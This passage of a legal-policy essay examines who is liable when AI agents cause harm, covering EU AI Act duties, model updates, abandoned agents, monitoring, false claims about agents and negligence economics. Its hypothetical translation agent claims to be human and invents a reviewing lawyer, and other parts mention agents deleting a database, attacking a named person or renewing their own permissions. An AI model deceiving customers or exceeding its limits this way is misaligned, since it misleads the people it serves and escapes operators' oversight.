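The European Commission set up an independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, whose 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, predates today's agents. The report proposed that operators should have to choose the right system for the task, monitor it and maintain it. Under the proposal, an operator whose technology posed no increased risk to others would be liable only if at fault in breaching these duties.

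The first duty affects how much work the other two require. An operator who gives a simple job to an agent with access to everything makes monitoring harder than it needs to be, because a narrower tool can go wrong in fewer ways and leaves less to watch.

The group paired these duties with duties on producers, who should design, describe and market their products so that operators can meet their own duties, and should keep monitoring the products after release. This matters for consumers, who can hardly monitor an assistant that shows as little of its activity as some of those in Staufer and colleagues' index. If the user of such an assistant misses a fault, its supplier deserves much of the blame.

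The group also proposed that if an operator didn't keep a log or refuses reasonable access to it, the court should presume in the victim's favour any part of the case the log would have settled, until the operator disproves it. An operator who has to pay because the product had no logging could then claim the money back from the producer. This would give both of them a reason to keep records. Under ordinary rules, those records may only help the other side.

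The EU never turned these proposals into a general duty of care for operators. Its closest equivalent, Article 26 of the AI Act, is narrower.

### What Article 26 requires

Article 26 applies to deployers of high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, and safety components in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a deployer must:

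- use the system according to its instructions;
- assign people to oversee it who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data under its control suits the system's purpose;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities if following the instructions may still create a risk covered by the Act;
- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider;
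- keep automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

The requirement to give overseers authority and support helps protect against the situation Elish described, in which a person with little control takes the blame. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* points out that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. A company should be able to say who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where the problem goes next. It should also be able to produce a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Knight's staff received warnings and had the power to act, but nobody had decided what those warnings meant or who should respond.

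Deployers monitor a system on the basis of the provider's instructions. The Act requires those instructions to cover maintenance and software updates, so a deployer that ignores them may breach Article 26. But if the instructions contain little detail, the deployer's duty is limited. Article 26 also contains no general duty to answer complaints from outsiders or to retire a system nobody needs, and it gives no right to compensation.

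The duties in Articles 25 and 26 of the Act don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

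Postponing the rules gave regulators time to prepare standards, but because older systems are exempt, a company with a recruitment agent from early 2027 can avoid the new duties by leaving the agent's design unchanged. Small repairs should not count as a significant change, but a cautious company might put off a useful redesign because it would bring the whole system under the Act.

Most of the agents discussed so far would remain outside Article 26 even in 2028. The listed high-risk purposes do not include fixing bugs in scientific software, deleting a car-rental company's database or booking a class. A hobbyist may not even be a deployer. Liability in these cases will still rest mainly on negligence, although a court could use Article 26 as a description of what a careful business does.

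### When a deployer becomes a provider

The provider of a high-risk system has heavier duties, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. An operator can acquire these duties without training a model. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

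In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool that ranks job applicants from their CVs. The company becomes the provider because it has given the system a high-risk purpose, even though it hasn't altered the model. If it instead gives the system to all its staff as a general assistant, and people in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs, it is much less clear whether the company becomes the provider. Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. The uncertainty is real, although the think tank CERRE published the paper in a series that received support or input from companies with an interest in the question, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

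The original provider must give the new one documentation, technical access and information about known failures, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. An operator that ignores that warning could therefore take on all the provider's duties without a right to the information needed to carry them out.

Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system may itself count as high-risk if its instructions and marketing present it as suitable for almost anything. A provider could not escape responsibility by excluding high-risk uses in its terms if its own examples promoted them. In such a case the original company would already be the provider of a high-risk system, and a customer would not become the provider merely by using it for recruitment.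 When the Commission published the draft in May 2026, it was still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

Agents create a further difficulty because their purpose can change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose a company tells its office assistant to clear a shared inbox, and the assistant starts ranking the job applications it finds there. Schnurr thinks Article 25 fits poorly when a system's effective purpose emerges from its own behaviour rather than from anyone's choice. Monitoring partly addresses this problem. The company didn't initially choose to use the assistant for recruitment, but if it sees the rankings and lets them continue, it has a much weaker case for saying that it never gave the agent that purpose.

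### When the developer changes the model

An agent may behave differently after its developer replaces the model, even if the operator has done everything right. The instructions, permissions and tools are the same, but the new model may interpret the instructions less strictly or try more ways around an obstacle. The operator may have no say in the change and no way to examine it.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Schnurr considers a supplier that upgrades the model inside a recruitment tool, significantly changing its accuracy, and concludes that whether this counts as a substantial modification depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated. The supplier therefore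 has a reason to describe future changes broadly at the start, since this may spare it a new assessment later.

Updating one system can also cause problems in another that relies on it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to warn staff if patients deteriorate afterwards. The second sets looser alarm thresholds for patients the first rates as low-risk. The first system's maker then recalibrates it on newer data, making it more accurate for elderly patients. Its scores now mean something slightly different, and the second system may give worse warnings because its maker tested it with the old scores. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. Only someone looking at both systems together, most likely at the hospital, could notice the problem.

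The 2019 expert group wanted producers to be strictly liable for defects that appear after release, if they still controlled updates. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, takes a similar approach. The group also distinguished between a frontend operator, who decides to use the technology and benefits from it, and a backend operator, who continuously defines its features and provides essential support. Where strict liability applies, it would fall on whichever operator has more control over the risk. The backend operator often has more control after a forced model change.

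Control is a sensible basis for dividing responsibility in negligence too. A developer that replaces a model without notice should answer for the harm this causes before operators could reasonably have noticed the change. After that, an operator can choose whether to keep the agent running. If a business notices on Monday that its agent is giving more generous refunds but leaves it running until Friday, it has little excuse for the refunds made on Thursday.

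Operators can prepare for such changes by recording which model version handled each task, staying on a fixed version where the developer offers one, and running a small set of test tasks after every change. The tests should include tasks the agent must refuse, since a new model may complete ordinary tasks better but observe limits less reliably. If the agent fails a test, the operator needs a way to restrict it or go back to the old version.

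But an operator can't keep the old model forever. Under the expert group's proposal for liability modelled on an employer's, a court would at first compare an autonomous system with a human doing the same job. Once such systems outperform humans, the court would compare the operator's system with similar technology that the operator could be expected to use. Refusing an upgrade might then count against an operator whose old model makes mistakes that newer ones avoid. A careful operator would test the replacement promptly, switch if it does better, and record the reasons for any delay.

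Some operators change the model themselves. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun switched it between models from several companies, none of which could have tested the combination. In that situation, the operator is almost entirely responsible for retesting the agent.

### When nobody is left to switch it off

An operator who loses interest in an agent is still its operator. Common-law courts are reluctant to hold people liable for failing to prevent harm, but they generally make an exception for those who created the danger. Someone who starts an agent and then forgets about it has created a danger. Forgetting is a weak defence because the operator's duty includes keeping track of the agent.

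Responsibility is harder to assign when the operator dies. A claim for something the operator did while alive can usually proceed against the estate, but if the agent causes harm months after the death, the claimant would have to argue that the operator should have arranged for someone to stop it. An executor who learns about the agent and leaves it running might be liable. Many executors will never learn of it, because an agent on a rented server is harder to notice than physical property in the operator's home.

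Some abandoned agents stop running when payments fail. A subscription lapses when the card expires, or a developer cuts off access to a model when the account runs out of credit. An agent that uses a free model on its owner's computer needs only electricity and an internet connection, so it can run for much longer. As it runs, it will fall further behind on patches, and nobody will read the complaints about it.

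Abandoned agents are hard to count because outsiders often can't tell them from attended ones. The operator of MJ Rathbun, for example, was still present while nobody claimed the agent. OpenClaw doesn't require registration, so nobody knows how many of its hundreds of thousands of installations are still attended. If even one in a thousand were not, there would be hundreds of unattended agents.

The best remedy is to have agents stop by default. An operator could give an agent permission to run for 30 days at a time, so that it stops unless a person logs in and renews the permission. The agent must not be able to renew its own permission, so the renewal control has to be outside the software the agent can edit. Similarly, a platform could suspend an automated account whose contact person no longer replies.

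This would interrupt some useful agents whose owners are on holiday or in hospital. For most tasks that is a minor drawback, and an operator whose agent does something essential can name a deputy, much as operators are already expected to do under Wikipedia's bot policy.

### How much monitoring is reasonable

The obvious objection to a duty to monitor is that it defeats the purpose of having an agent. If an agent takes 400 steps a day and its operator spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checking takes three hours and twenty minutes a day, and the operator might as well have done the job alone. IMDA's group had a similar concern when it proposed judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user".

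The objection is right about constant watching. People also watch badly when almost everything they see is fine. They start approving requests without reading them, so a rule that requires approval for every step may produce very little supervision. Constant watching would not have saved Knight Capital either, because its staff knew something was wrong as the losses grew but couldn't work out how to stop them. An automatic limit on the total value of its trades would have helped far more.

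IMDA's group discussed graduated oversight as an alternative. Software monitors routine, low-risk tasks and calls a person only for exceptions, while a person must approve significant decisions beforehand. If five of the agent's 400 daily steps are significant, checking them at the same pace takes two and a half minutes. The operator must choose those five well and must not leave the choice to the agent. Alice's instruction gave her so little protection because it left that choice to her assistant.

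Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, voluntary guidance that the same agency published in January 2026, takes this approach for businesses. Under the framework, companies should assess and limit an agent's risks before starting, make people meaningfully accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life, and help end users take responsibility. Making people accountable includes deciding when someone must approve an action. The framework also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much, which is another reason to keep approvals few enough that people take them seriously.

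An operator can therefore monitor less by allowing the agent to do less. If an agent can only draft emails, its owner needs to check them before sending. An agent that can email strangers all night needs limits on volume and recipients, alerts, and someone who will see a complaint the next morning. If its owner can't provide these, the reasonable choice is to limit the agent to drafting.

The standard should also depend on who the operator is. IMDA's group suggested the non-technical standard for a general-purpose assistant sold to the public, and noted that the law can set different standards for different people, as it does for executive and non-executive company directors. A company with an engineering team should have continuous logs, automatic alerts and someone on call. A consumer should be able to rely on the supplier for patches and warnings, and should have to do little more than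 set sensible limits, respond to alerts and stop using an assistant that has plainly gone wrong.

Hobbyists like MJ Rathbun's operator fall in between. They run agents for personal reasons and often alone, but someone who can install OpenClaw, set up a virtual machine and switch between several companies' models has technical skill. It is reasonable to expect such a person to approve any post about a named individual, check the agent's public activity once a day, and switch it off the first time they find something like the attack on Shambaugh, though not to watch it through the night.

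## False claims about what an agent is and how it works

Customers who know that nobody reviews an agent's work can check it before relying on it, but they probably won't bother if they wrongly believe that a person reviews everything. An operator's description of an agent therefore affects how much care other people take, and a false one can cause harm even when the agent does exactly what its operator intended.

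Some false statements are about the operator's business, like the specialist titles that the chatbot in Hamm invented for two doctors. Others are about the agent, and these fall into four groups:

- Software poses as a human. The people it talks to give it trust, sympathy or private information that they might have kept from a machine.
- Humans pose as software. Investors pay for technology that doesn't exist, and customers hand their orders to workers they don't know about.
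- A company overstates what its agent can do, or how closely people supervise it. Buyers then skip the lawyer or the second opinion they would otherwise have paid for.
- An agent hides its technical identity or its principal. Websites can't apply their rules on automated visitors, and the other side of a deal can't tell whose interests the agent serves.

An agent can be honest about what it is and still be wrong about who operates it. TomWikiAssist told Wikipedia's editors that it was software, but named itself as its own operator.

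### What a claimant or regulator has to prove

American law has three main tests for a false statement of this kind, and they differ most in what the speaker must have known.

| | Deception under section 5 of the FTC Act | Fraud | Negligent misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Irrelevant, so an honest mistake can count | The speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true | The speaker failed to take reasonable care |
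| Who was misled | The claim only has to be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | In a civil claim, someone who relied on the statement | Someone who reasonably relied on it and to whom the speaker owed a duty |
| Loss | No need to prove any | Necessary in a civil claim | Necessary |
| Who can act | The FTC | The victim, or prosecutors under criminal fraud laws | The victim |

A violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act is the easiest to prove, and the company's motive makes no difference. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau explained in a March speech that "material" means affecting what consumers choose or do (Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable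 Advertising Law Symposium*).

Still, the FTC can't treat every slogan as a promise. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the agency presumes an express claim matters to consumers, but may need surveys or similar evidence to prove what an advertisement implied. Sayyed would class "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, an obvious exaggeration that buyers don't take literally. A company that gives a false impression can't fix it with a correction in the fine print of its terms of service.

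Fraud is much harder to prove. In the English case *Derry v Peek* (1889), a tram company's prospectus announced that it had the right to use steam power. The right depended on official consent, which the directors honestly expected but did not get. The House of Lords held that they had not committed fraud, because an honest belief, even a foolish one, is a defence. That defence is not available to a speaker who doesn't care whether a statement is true.

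Negligent misrepresentation covers some careless speakers whom fraud does not. Jake Moffatt won on this claim against Air Canada. But it requires a relationship close enough to create a duty, which usually exists with a customer but not with a stranger on the internet. Section 5 covers only business conduct, so a hobbyist with nothing to sell who misleads many people may not be liable under any of the three tests.

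### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. They wanted to measure how persuasive a language model could be when readers didn't know it was one. The people their accounts posed as included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the target's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. Forum users gave the accounts more than 100 "deltas", which users award when a comment changes their view.

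The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the university's ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to follow the platform's rules. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment, and the moderators told everyone else in April 2025. In their defence, the researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful. If anything, this makes their responsibility clearer, because a person reviewed and approved each invented survivor or counsellor.

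The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter ethical review, and the researchers agreed not to publish their results. Reddit banned the accounts and announced that it would make formal legal demands.

The three legal tests would have done little to help the people on the forum. The researchers knew that the rape survivor didn't exist, and such knowledge is normally the hardest part of a fraud claim to prove. But someone who changes their mind about a political question has no loss they can measure in money, and the researchers weren't selling anything. The damage is mostly to trust, because a real survivor who posts on the forum today has to persuade readers who have good reason to suspect a bot.

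### Human workers behind the software

Nate was an American start-up that said its app could buy things from any online shop with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed the purchases without human intervention except in unusual cases. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and the SEC brought a parallel civil case. Prosecutors allege that workers in a Philippine call centre entered the orders by hand, that the automation rate was effectively zero, and that Saniger kept that figure from most of his staff. Nate had raised more than $40 million, but it ran out of money and sold its assets in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly everything.

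The alleged secrecy matters because it is evidence that Saniger knew his claims were false. If he had believed an over-optimistic engineer, he would have much the same defence as the directors in *Derry v Peek*. Most of Nate's customers presumably received what they ordered, so they would have a weaker case than its investors.

It is fine for people to help an automated system if the company is honest about it. Self-driving cars are a useful comparison. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports on seven American companies whose cars request guidance from remote workers when the software can't proceed or is uncertain how to. All seven refused to disclose how often this happens, so outsiders can't judge how autonomous the cars are. In one case of remote help going wrong, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus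 after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offence to advertise a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself. Like section 5, this provision applies when confusion is likely, even if the company didn't intend to mislead.

A company may also have a legal reason to play down its human workers. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman imagines a remote worker who mistakenly presses "go" at a red light and causes a crash. The worker is plainly a driver at that moment. The company then changes the job title from "operator" to "assistant" and advertises the vehicle as fully autonomous, without altering anything technical. It can then argue that no person was driving, which pushes victims from negligence claims to product liability claims, which are slower and more expensive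 to win. Koopman is an engineer and doesn't offer this as legal advice, and a sensible judge would look past the job title. But operators of office agents have the same temptation to give their human reviewers a title like "quality assistants", even though it doesn't change what the reviewers approved.

### Robot lawyers and other overstated abilities

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired any lawyers to assess it. DoNotPay settled in September 2024. It paid $193,000, agreed to warn past subscribers about the service's limitations, and may not claim that the product matches a professional unless it has evidence. The FTC issued the final order in January 2025.

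The FTC didn't have to show that anyone at DoNotPay disbelieved the slogan. Under its substantiation rule, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so making a claim without testing it can violate section 5. This makes section 5 well suited to claims about AI agents, whose sellers may believe their own advertising.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to Mufarrige, the FTC alleged that the company advertised 98.3% accuracy when its own tests had found 53.2% on non-academic writing, barely better than chance. Writers who never bought such a detector are among those with the most to lose, because a customer may wrongly accuse them of using AI. Section 5 of the FTC Act helps them only indirectly, by stopping the false claim.

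Companies that sell the tools face less legal risk when a customer uses them to deceive people. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, the writing-tool company that Ferguson had not wanted to penalise. Mufarrige defends the decision by arguing that the complaint hadn't alleged that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that any particular customer would break the law. On that view, an operator who uses a general-purpose agent to post fake reviews is responsible for them, but the agent's supplier generally isn't.

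The FTC has also begun to look at agents that serve someone other than their user. In July 2026 it published a draft policy on AI companies that steer their systems towards undisclosed objectives. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the agency's earlier AI work had largely concerned claims about capability. The draft mainly concerns political bias in chatbots, but the principle would cover a shopping agent that secretly favours the retailers who pay its maker. Sayyed thinks the draft assumes too much about what consumers expect. He would confine it to things someone can check, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. That would suit agents well, because a log can show whether an agent stayed within the $100 limit its seller advertised, while nobody can prove that it gave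 the best possible advice.

### Comet and Amazon

Comet is a web browser made by Perplexity, with an optional assistant that shops and does other tasks at the user's request. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. All communication with Amazon goes through the browser on the user's computer.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) says the dispute centers on Perplexity's decision not to use a user-agent string that would have shown when the assistant was active and let Amazon block it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Amazon alleged Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user, and that Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a competitor that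 undermined Amazon's advertising.

The technology blog Educated Guesswork separates the complaint that Comet "advertises itself as Chrome" from Amazon's other complaints, about security and about customers missing out on a personalised shop. On its own, the Chrome complaint is fairly weak, because Comet uses the same open-source base as Chrome, and browsers have for decades included each other's names in their user-agent strings so that websites would work properly. The more serious problem is that Amazon couldn't tell from the string whether a person or an agent was clicking.

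Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal hacking law and its Californian counterpart, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August because the user, rather than Perplexity, was probably accessing Amazon's computers. The judges also thought Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm was weak. They reasoned that if the assistant made shopping worse, customers would blame the assistant they had chosen to use.

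On 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's further attempt to stop Comet (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon soon returned to the lower court, and now accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 21 September 2026). The accusation could matter a good deal because, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) emphasises, the August ruling depended on Perplexity's servers never communicating directly with Amazon's.

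None of these rulings decided whether Perplexity had deceived anyone, because hacking law concerns who entered a computer and whether they had permission. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, "including tort claims" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). A deception claim would also be difficult. Comet's users knew they were using an agent. Amazon's servers may have classified the agent as a human user, but Amazon knew what Comet was doing, so it would struggle to show that it had relied on the disguise.

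Contract is a better fit, and the court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. But those terms bind Amazon's customers. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that the provisions on agents address users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", and so not Perplexity. A customer could therefore break the contract because of a string that Perplexity chose and that most customers have never heard of. The customer and Perplexity share the operator's role, as Alice and her supplier did, but Perplexity controls the string. Holding the customer responsible for it would be a good example of what Elish warned about.

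### Rules that require disclosure

Legislators can require people to disclose AI before anyone is misled, as Article 50 of the EU AI Act has done since 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) confirms that this year's amendments postponed only certain obligations. The duty to mark content applies from 2 December 2026 for generative systems that were on the market before August.

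The Act divides transparency duties between providers and deployers, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). A provider must design its system to let people who deal directly with it know that it is an AI, and must put machine-readable marks on generated content. A deployer must tell people about deepfakes, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, and AI-written text on matters of public interest that is published without human review or editorial control. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

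Article 50 makes the provider responsible for the duty that matters most for agents, telling people that they are dealing with software, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A shop that installs a ready-made sales agent has no separate duty under Article 50 to announce it, but a business that commissions an agent and puts it into service under its own name is itself the provider. Article 50 also doesn't require anyone to disclose who runs the agent, so a system could comply and still leave someone in Shambaugh's position with nobody to contact.

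California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The law applies only if the user also intends to deceive the person about the content of the message in order to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote. Users who clearly and conspicuously disclose that the account is a bot are not liable under it.

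Each of these conditions excludes some cases. The Zurich bots would probably have been lawful, because the researchers weren't selling anything or trying to swing an election. An honest advertisement posted by a fake person may be lawful too, since only the speaker is false. The intent requirement leaves the largest gap for AI agents, which can mislead people without anyone having planned it. California's newer law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, drops that requirement. Operators must notify users whenever a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. But the law covers only chatbots designed for companionship, not those used only for customer service.

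### When the agent lies without instructions

In the Zurich and Nate cases, people chose the deception. Responsibility is less obvious when the agent makes up the false statement itself.

Suppose a small firm runs an agent that sells translations of rental contracts. A customer asks whether a lawyer has checked her translation. The agent says that it is a human employee and that a colleague named Maria, a lawyer, checked it that morning. No Maria works there, and nobody told the agent to mention one. The translation omits the word "not" from the clause on subletting, so the customer sublets a room and has to pay her landlord a $2,000 penalty.

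Under section 5, the firm's innocence is no defence. The statement was false, a reasonable customer would believe it, and a lawyer's review is an obvious reason to buy. The Canadian and German rulings suggest that judges would attribute the agent's words to the firm, even if the firm said they weren't its own. The firm has a better argument in a footnote to the FTC's July draft, which separates deliberate steering from hallucinations caused by the limits of the technology. Sayyed wants the agency to keep that distinction and extend it. However, the footnote limits a theory about hidden objectives, and the Maria claim concerns what the customer was paying for. In practice, the FTC is unlikely to pursue a company over one bad answer, but it would have a much stronger reason to do so if the agent had introduced Maria to hundreds of customers.

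Fraud is the test most favourable to the firm. The people there knew that no lawyer reviewed translations, but the agent told the customer that one did. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the English Court of Appeal refused to establish fraud by combining a principal's knowledge with his human agent's false statement. The owner of a bungalow knew that it had a history of subsidence, and his estate agent, who didn't, assured the buyers that they could get a mortgage on it. The court's reason was that neither man had been dishonest. The result would have been different if the owner had deliberately kept the agent ignorant so that he would say something false.

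The translation firm has the same defence, with the same exception. An operator who tells an agent to "sound human and never lose a sale" hasn't ordered it to invent a lawyer, but might have trouble persuading a court that the invention was unwelcome. A court should consider what the operator's instructions rewarded as well as their wording, as with the participants in the dice experiments.

The customer's best claim is negligent misrepresentation. She paid the firm, had a good reason to ask, and can show that she would otherwise have had the contract checked. The firm will have to explain what it did to prevent false answers. A sensible tester would ask "Are you human?" and "Has anyone checked this?" early on, so a firm that never tried them has a poor excuse. If it tested both many times and the agent always answered truthfully, it may well have taken reasonable care, and the customer could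 lose. Her claim depends on the false statement about Maria, because the agent's claim to be human caused her no separate loss. If the translation had been correct, she could recover nothing for either statement.

The disclosure rules would be less useful to her. The firm escapes California's bot law because it never intended to mislead anyone. Under Article 50, a regulator would ask whether the provider had designed the agent so that customers learned they were dealing with AI. That duty doesn't cover the claim about Maria. It would be different if the agent published news articles and falsely credited them to a human editor. Such articles can go without an AI label if a person has actually reviewed them and someone takes editorial responsibility.

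Until somebody at the firm reads the conversation, the firm has made a mistake. If it then leaves the agent running and the agent tells the next customer about Maria, the firm knows what is going on, and a fraud claim becomes realistic. Not reading the logs is also risky, because deliberately avoiding the truth can count as recklessness, and a firm that never looks will find it hard to prove that it took care.

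Most of this isn't hard to prevent. The firm can state on the page itself that customers are talking to an AI, so that the notice remains even if the model contradicts it. Statements about human review need stricter controls. The ordering system could add "checked by" and a name only after that person has logged in and approved the document, and the agent could direct customers who ask about review to that line. The agent might still invent a reviewer, but the customer could check its answer against a reliable record.

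### Whether compulsory disclosure punishes honest operators

There is good evidence that disclosing that a caller is a bot reduces sales. In a field experiment published in 2019 by Xueming Luo and colleagues, more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot didn't identify itself, it sold as well as experienced staff. When it said at the start of the call that it was a bot, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers became curt, and thought the bot knew less and cared less than a person would. The software was just as capable when it identified itself, so an honest operator appears to have lost most of its sales to prejudice.

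Honest agents may also lose access altogether. TechCrunch's *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing* reports Perplexity's argument that an assistant has the same permissions as the user it acts for, and so doesn't need to identify itself. Amazon replied that other companies' agents do identify themselves, and that anyone who buys on a customer's behalf should act openly and respect a shop's decision about whether to take part. But Amazon sells its own goods and advertising, and might refuse an agent because the agent finds better prices elsewhere. The Ninth Circuit had some sympathy with this concern, since it thought banning the assistant would give shoppers fewer options and hold back a new technology for no good reason.

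The sales figures also support the case for disclosure. If four-fifths of buyers walk away when they learn they are talking to a machine, that fact affects their choice, which is what "material" means under section 5. Some of these buyers may be prejudiced, but others may want someone who can be embarrassed, disciplined or sued, and none of them owe the seller an explanation. An operator who makes a sale by withholding a fact the buyer would have acted on takes that decision away from the buyer.

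Honest operators suffer most when disclosure is voluntary, because they announce their agents and their rivals don't. A compulsory rule doesn't necessarily put them at a disadvantage. If everyone has to disclose, buyers who want a human can go to a company that employs one, and the rest will choose between agents on price and quality. This works only if someone enforces the rule. A law that careful companies obey and anonymous ones ignore would be worse for honest operators than no law.

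Amazon has a good reason to want to know whether a visitor is an agent, since agents can put a heavy load on a site, make strange purchases and misread pages. Those risks are a weaker reason to exclude every agent that identifies itself truthfully. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman observes that website owners need some power to keep out hostile traffic, but will always claim more than they need. One compromise would require agents to identify themselves and use competition law to limit the grounds on which a dominant shop may turn them away.

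How much an operator should have to disclose could also depend on what the other person is deciding. Someone considering legal or medical advice needs to know at the start whether a person is involved, and whether that person has read the advice or only owns the company. A shop that receives full payment for a printer needs to know much less. For ordinary purchases, Utah requires a business to say that a customer is dealing with AI only if the customer clearly asks. This rule lets honest operators begin the conversation as they like, but it relies on the agent answering truthfully, which the translation firm's agent didn't do.

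## Negligence, strict liability and insurance for operators

An operator who limits an agent properly, maintains it and describes it truthfully has probably taken reasonable care. If the agent still harms a stranger, the stranger bears the loss under negligence, while the operator pays under strict liability. The choice of rule also affects how carefully operators run their agents and how much they run them.

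### Care and activity

Lawyers and economists often compare negligence and strict liability using a model that Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, published in 1980. The model counts both what people spend on precautions and the harm from accidents that still happen. If an operator spends *x* on care for each task, and an accident that causes harm *h* then has probability *p(x)*, the best level of care minimizes the total cost, *x + p(x)h*. The operator separately decides how often to run the task, which Shavell called the activity level. A task is worth running only if its value exceeds that minimum cost.

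Suppose a task, such as having an agent update an order on another company's system, is worth $8 to the operator. If nobody reviews the agent's work, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it goes wrong and causes $50,000 of harm to others. A review costs $2 and lowers that chance to 1 in 5,000.

| Cost per task | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Review | $0 | $2 |
| Expected harm to others | $50 | $10 |
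| Total cost to society | $50 | $12 |
| Operator's cost under negligence | $50 | $2 |
| Operator's cost under strict liability | $50 | $12 |
| Operator's cost under strict liability, with only $2,000 to lose | $2 | $2.40 |

Review is worthwhile because $2 spent on it prevents $40 of expected harm. But even with review, the task costs $12 in total and is worth only $8, so nobody should run it.

Under negligence, a court would treat review as reasonable care, so an operator who reviews owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. The operator pays $2, gains $8 and runs the task, while strangers bear the $10 cost of those accidents. Under strict liability, the operator has to bear that $10 itself, so it stops running the task.

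A court could in theory find it negligent to run the task at all. It would need to know that the task was worth only $8, and courts seldom look into how much an activity is worth. For example, they ask whether a driver was speeding but rarely whether the trip was necessary.

Negligence and strict liability lead to different decisions only for tasks worth between $2 and $12. If a task is worth $15, the operator reviews it and runs it under either rule, and the rule only determines who bears the remaining $10 of expected harm. Low-value tasks are the kind people give to agents, though. Someone doing $8 tasks by hand soon runs out of hours, but a company can have an agent do 10,000 of them. The company would gain $80,000 and spend $20,000 on review, and it could expect two incidents that cost other people $100,000 in total.

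### Operators with little to lose

The last row of the table shows a judgment-proof operator, meaning one that can't pay the damages a court would award. Because it has only $2,000 to lose, its expected cost from skipping review is $2. Review would reduce this to 40 cents but would itself cost $2. Even under strict liability, the operator therefore runs the task without review and gains $8 while imposing $50 of expected harm on strangers.

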